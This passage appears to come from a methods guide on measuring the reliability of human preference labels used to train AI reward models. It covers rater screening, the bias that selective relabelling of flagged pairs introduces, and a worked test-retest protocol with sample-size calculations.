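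Somani chose the screening rule after seeing the results. Somani first noticed the excluded rater because they took about seven seconds per comparison, rather than the expected 90 to 120, and agreed poorly with the other judges, and considered the repeat score only after that. As Somani acknowledges, someone tossing a coin would get four or more consistent triplets 35% of the time. The repeat score therefore can't distinguish this rater from a guesser, and the response time is better evidence of carelessness.

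Twelve triplets are also too few to separate guessers from honest raters who find the pairs close. Excluding everyone with four or fewer consistent triplets would remove 84% of coin-tossers, but also 16% of raters who choose their favoured response 80% of the time on every pair, and about half of those who choose it 70% of the time. Using pairs with an obvious answer would exclude fewer honest raters, but the screen would then detect only gross inattention. With either kind of pair, the developer should set the rule before looking at the labels.

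### Relabelling suspect pairs

A developer can also ask people to check doubtful labels instead of discarding them. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on labels from a language model, then looked for pairs where the reward model's margin contradicted the label. They automatically reversed the labels it contradicted most strongly, sent other suspect pairs to human raters, and repeated the process with a newly trained reward model. The resulting labels matched human preferences about as well as full human labelling did, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

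The errors in this trial came from a language model, and the method may work less well on human labels. Like other software used to find suspicious labels, the reward model could miss errors it has learned to reproduce, and it could flag labels that reflect unusual tastes.

Relabelling can appear to work even when nothing was wrong with the original labels. Suppose raters choose A 70% of the time on a pair, and the reward model correctly scores A higher. A label for B looks suspect, and when the developer asks again, the new answer is A 70% of the time. Counting each change as a corrected error would be a mistake, because the original answer reflected ordinary wavering. If the developer rechecks only the labels for B and replaces them with the new answers, A's share of the labels rises from 70% to 91%.

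When raters rejudge pairs that software has flagged as suspect, one safeguard is to keep both the original and the new labels. Another is to mix in randomly chosen pairs and have the original raters judge all of them without seeing their earlier answers. If raters change their answers equally often on flagged and random pairs, the software has not found unusually unreliable labels.

### A worked retest protocol

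To measure test-retest agreement to within five percentage points in an ordinary preference project, a developer should draw pairs at random from those that raters are already judging. Selecting pairs with strong preferences would make agreement look too high, and selecting disputed pairs would make it look too low. Two raters should judge each selected pair so that the data also show inter-rater agreement.

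Two weeks is a reasonable retest interval, because raters will have forgotten more by then than after a few hours or days. Nobody has established how long people remember choices between AI responses, so retesting some raters sooner would help show how much memory affects their answers. A third session after another two weeks would help separate noise from real changes in preference.

In the second session, each rater judges 80 pairs in a balanced or shuffled order, spread over several sittings. The instructions, screen layout and answer options stay the same, and raters cannot see their earlier choices.

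| Type of pair | Number per rater | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, same order | 20 | Test-retest agreement with positions unchanged |
| Repeated, sides swapped | 20 | Shows any order effect when compared with the row above |
| Repeated, one response plainly better | 4 | Helps to estimate the flip rate |
| Two identical responses | 4 | Checks attention and any habit of choosing one side |
| New | 32 | Hides the repeats and supplies ordinary training labels |

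The developer also adds the four plain contrasts to the first session, and should analyse them and the identical pairs separately. A rater who repeatedly prefers one of two identical texts, despite having a tie option, probably isn't reading them.

If agreement is 70%, estimating it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 320, independent repeats. Repeats from one rater are not fully independent, since some people are more consistent than others. If each rater does m repeats and the correlation between results from the same rater is ρ, the developer has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

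| Repeats per rater | Raters needed if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 47 | 62 |
| 20 | 17 | 32 | 47 |
| 40 | 9 | 24 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.05 means raters' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The raters in the two-week study by Abercrombie and colleagues varied much less, but they all had perfect approval records. Somani's four mathematicians varied more. At a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 32 raters with 20 repeats in each order, or 1,280 ordinary repeats in total. Assigning two raters to each pair widens the margin slightly.

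Some raters won't return, so the developer would have to start with 60 at the completion rate in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues. Comparing the first-session labels of those who returned and those who didn't would help show whether the more careful raters had stayed.

The report should give agreement separately for each order, with the number of raters and a margin of error that allows for several repeats per person. It should also separate reversed preferences from changes to or from a tie. For example, in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, two people gave the same verdict on 44% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 10%.

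*Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* (2025) recommends measuring inter-rater agreement while designing the task and again throughout data collection. A developer can follow the same schedule to keep its measurement of test-retest reliability current.

Testing whether a new labeling method improves reliability takes more data than measuring agreement once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 75%, a trial needs about 1,250 independent repeats under each method. If the same raters use both methods, in counterbalanced order and on different pairs, stable differences in the raters' consistency largely cancel out, and the trial needs fewer extra repeats to compensate for having several from the same person.
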